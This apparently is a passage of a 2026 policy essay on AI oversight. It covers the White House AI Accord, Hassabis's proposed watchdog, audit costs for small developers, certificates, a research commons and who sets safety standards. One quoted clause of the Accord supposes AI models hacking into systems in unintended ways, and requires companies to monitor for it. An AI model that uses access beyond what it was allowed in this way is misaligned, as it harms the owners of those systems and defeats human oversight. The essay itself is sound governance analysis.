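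The proposal attracted wide support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan with the Federal Aviation Administration because it would let a federal agency block a release from the first day. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis said he wanted his proposed body running within months, ideally by the end of the year.

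FINRA's record is a reason for caution. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found that FINRA gave no firms its warning label for high-risk brokerages in the first year it could, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. If an AI body enforced its rules the same way, they would most constrain companies that could not afford the fines.

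### What the six companies signed

The Accord of 29 September fits on one page. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
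- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies examines the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody could prove they had failed to honor. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and establish standards together. This reading is slightly harsh, because the companies also wrote that they were "committed to doing this", but their firmest language does concern the joint standards work, which gives them influence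 over everyone else.

The White House added dates on 3 December, after officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The White House's list of companies named SpaceX in place of xAI.

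These dates make the promises easier to check. On 1 January, anyone can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor. The dates don't guarantee that the auditor is any good, because each company chooses its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that they did not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore have its controls assessed by the firm that designed them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter professional rules, but the accord's text clearly lacks these definitions.

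None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report, or even to say what the auditor examined. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the December deadline with the evaluators they already have.

The Accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that falsely advertised an audit might still face a lawsuit for deceiving customers, but one that quietly hired a lenient auditor would have kept its commitment. Officials could also retaliate informally, as some people suspect they did against Anthropic in June, but such a threat gives companies no rule to follow.

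Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On 30 November he argued that only a law could secure general compliance, because one company is enough to break a voluntary promise. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that he wants audits by the government or licensed firms, and a power to block models that lack adequate safety guarantees.

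### How checking could protect the largest companies

The simplest argument is that an audit with a fixed price takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Suppose an audit costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $100 billion in revenue and 5% for one with $100 million. Lawmakers can change these shares by exempting small companies or changing who pays.

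| Arrangement | Developer with $100 billion in revenue | Developer with $100 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own audit | $5 million (0.005%) | $5 million (5%) |
| Audits required only above $500 million in revenue | $5 million (0.005%) | Nothing, but also no audit |
| Taxpayers pay for both audits | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both pay the same percentage of revenue into a fund | $9.99 million (0.01%) | About $10,000 (0.01%) |

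An exemption protects small companies, but a developer whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would owe $5 million after adding only $2 million in sales. Like the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, an exemption based on revenue could also miss a dangerous model with few customers.

Comparing audit fees with revenue can also overstate the burden. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit only from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. A $5 million audit would add at most 1.5% to that spending. The lightest audit on AVERI's scale costs $300,000 to $600,000, less than 1% of revenue even for the smaller company in the example. Fees of this size are unlikely to stop a serious competitor from developing frontier models, though they could matter a lot to a company that only adapts other developers' models.

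Delay may cost more than the fee. If a review held up a startup's first product for a month, a company spending $20 million a month would lose that amount, four times the cost of the audit, with no other product to sell. A large developer would keep selling its older models. The startup could avoid most of this loss by submitting its finished model while it prepared the launch, provided the reviewers started promptly. It would again be at a disadvantage if the queue favoured companies with permanent liaison staff.

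Some delays would hurt the leading developers most. Amodei has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a substantially more capable model to build the next one. Competitors with weaker models would have that time to catch up.

Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* argues against Hassabis's plan in more detail. The large developers would pay for the body and help write its first tests, and so influence which models it counts as frontier models. This would not require bad faith, because engineers naturally propose tests for problems they have already met, using tools they already own. A newcomer with an unusual design might then fail a test, or need months to adapt to it, for reasons unrelated to safety.

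The frontier line would also need constant adjustment. Tech Trenches cites Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building most models, roughly triples every year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $12 million in four years. If the line stayed where it was, the body would end up reviewing small companies that Hassabis meant to exempt. Raising the line would spare them, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if it were cheaper to train. The body should therefore raise the line for general ability but not for specific dangers like this.

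Open-weight developers would come under particular pressure. A company that sells access to a closed model can repair its safeguards after release, watch for misuse and ban customers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can do none of these things, and users can remove the safeguards. A requirement to monitor models "during deployment" therefore suits closed models much better. Hassabis's framework could cover both open and closed models. Including open models is defensible because a dangerous one can't be recalled, but the same review would be harder for them to pass.

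Tech Trenches adds that an American review could delay domestic open-weight models while foreign ones remained available for download everywhere else. Any national scheme has this weakness. However, the Accord does not look like an alliance against open models, since Meta, one of its signatories, has released some of the most capable open-weight models in the West.

### What a certificate could do for an unknown company

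The opposite argument is that a trusted outside check would let a smaller developer prove that it has better safeguards. Without one, a hospital that can't inspect a model has to judge it by the developer's reputation, and so does an official deciding which models a government may use. That favours famous developers even if a smaller one has better safeguards.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that a famous developer's safeguards are sound, but only a 60% chance for a developer it has never heard of. A strict auditor passes 90% of sound systems and 10% of unsound ones. If the unknown developer passes, the hospital should raise its estimate from 60% to about 93%, which is higher than its estimate for the famous developer without an audit. If the famous developer also passes, its estimate rises to about 99%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 6.

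This works only if the audit is strict. If the auditor passed 60% of unsound systems, the unknown company would reach only 69% after passing and the famous one 93%, so most of the gap would remain. An unpublished report would help neither company. The Accord sets no standard for auditors and doesn't require reports to be published, so it is poorly designed to help a small competitor. Hassabis doesn't say whether his body would publish its results.

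Desai says a buyer would need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined, what they left out and whether they were free to report bad news. She also warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A cheaper route may be developing in business software, where suppliers already commission SOC 2 reports on their security controls to satisfy customers. The American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC have announced a combination of these reports and quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

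Even a good certificate has to bring in enough extra profit to cover its fee. If the smaller company in the earlier example keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, it needs another $10 million in sales, or 10% growth, to recover the $5 million fee. One or two large contracts might provide that. A company with no realistic chance of such contracts would bear the cost without gaining the sales.

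### Knowledge outside the companies

Even with a certificate, outsiders still depend on an auditor's access. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, wants more people to be able to study frontier AI for themselves. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But he thinks a few private companies are using safety to decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do. His example is Anthropic's plan to lower the quality of some answers without telling users. Anthropic reversed the plan after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

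He proposes a "research commons" that would bring together leading researchers from many institutions and give them state-of-the-art models and large amounts of computing power. Governments, philanthropists and willing companies would finance it. It could not match the largest developers' budgets, but he hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards new designs, evaluations and alignment techniques that the companies might overlook.

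Konwinski argues that safety comes from correcting errors, and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly challenge assumptions. The argument is persuasive for research, but aviation also depends on investigators who can demand a manufacturer's records. A research commons would not have that power, so it could not have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors. It could train people to recognise such problems, which would help with the shortage of auditors, and give officials someone to consult who did not work for a developer.

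Three former officials and policy researchers make a more specific proposal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would split the work of Hassabis's body into writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools and carrying out evaluations. Companies could fund the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but funding for the specifications would have to come from outside the industry, because these define what "safe" and "tested" mean. They also warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

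Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model as often as they like, without a contract, and publish whatever they find. They can also examine its internal activity, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. A released version stays fixed, so another team can repeat the test years later. Aisle's experiments with small models after the Mythos announcement, for example, gave outsiders a rough baseline for Anthropic's claim when almost nobody could use Mythos itself.

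Such a baseline also helps officials judge whether restricting a closed model would achieve anything. If the best open model fails at a dangerous task, that doesn't show a closed model is safe, because the closed model might still succeed. Outsiders also can't learn about a closed product's filters, training records or internal use by studying open models. And each open release gives attackers the same freedom as researchers. For the most dangerous abilities, a research commons could keep the weights on secure computers and let approved researchers work on them there, though this would be less open than Konwinski wants.

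### Two kinds of power

A company can have power over the market without power over the standard, or the reverse. The first is the ability to keep competitors out or to charge more because they are weak, and the second is the ability to decide what the test measures, who has to take it and what counts as a pass. Exempting small developers from fees would lower a barrier to the market but leave the large companies free to write the test. The fund in the table has a similar drawback, because the larger developer would pay 99.9% of the cost and might gain influence over the body it funds if it could threaten to withdraw the money. A compulsory charge fixed by law would remove that threat.

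Evidence about market effects is still thin, partly because most of the checks haven't begun. The signatories have until the end of December to hire auditors under the Accord, and the Illinois audits start in 2028. Tech Trenches relies on a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration, which put the annual cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 people and $7,755 in firms with more than 500. Those figures are old and contested, and they cover the whole economy. Cédric O, who had an interest in lighter rules as a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, predicted that the European Union's AI Act could kill a company of about 20 people.

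Regulators could fairly easily collect better data by recording what each developer pays for its audit, how long each review takes and how many developers abandon a release because of the review. The critics would have a strong case if small companies waited longer than large ones for reviews of similar models, or if new developers stopped appearing after a rule took effect. Illinois will offer a useful comparison between companies just above and just below its $500 million threshold, although there may be too few for firm conclusions.

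The claim that certificates help unknown firms needs its own test. Researchers could show the same audit report to several hundred purchasing managers, with a famous developer's name on half the copies and an unknown developer's name on the other half. A third group would see the unknown name without the report. If the report closed most of the gap in managers' willingness to buy from the two developers, certificates would be working as their supporters expect. Researchers could then check contract records to see whether managers make the same choices in real purchases.

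There is already direct evidence that developers influence the standard. The Accord's signatories promised in writing to set standards together, and Hassabis would have developers help design the first tests. In August the White House reviewed its model-evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it (Fortune, 2026), so a startup could not read rules that its largest competitors had seen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

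This shows that the large companies have an opportunity to skew a standard in their own favour, but not that they have done so. To show that they had, outsiders would need the drafts, each company's comments and the changes that followed. They could also compare test results. If the signatories did much better than other developers on tests they had helped write, but no better on independent tests of the same danger, the tests they had helped write would probably be biased.

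Competition law covers part of the problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories' meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on how to test for a jailbreak is ordinary standard-setting, but an agreement among competitors to release models more slowly would directly restrict the market. Hassabis's body could coordinate such a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. It would be safer to leave that decision to a public official acting under a law, with the companies supplying evidence. Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have argued that competition prevents power from becoming too concentrated, though they also want common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind.

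Tech Trenches proposes a public process for deciding how to set the frontier threshold, when to update it and which rules on conflicts of interest to adopt. Small developers could then object before a rule took effect. This would take longer than a meeting of six companies, and officials would still need to keep some test questions secret. Officials could start by publishing the parts of the August framework that don't reveal those questions, so that a startup could prepare for the same review as OpenAI.
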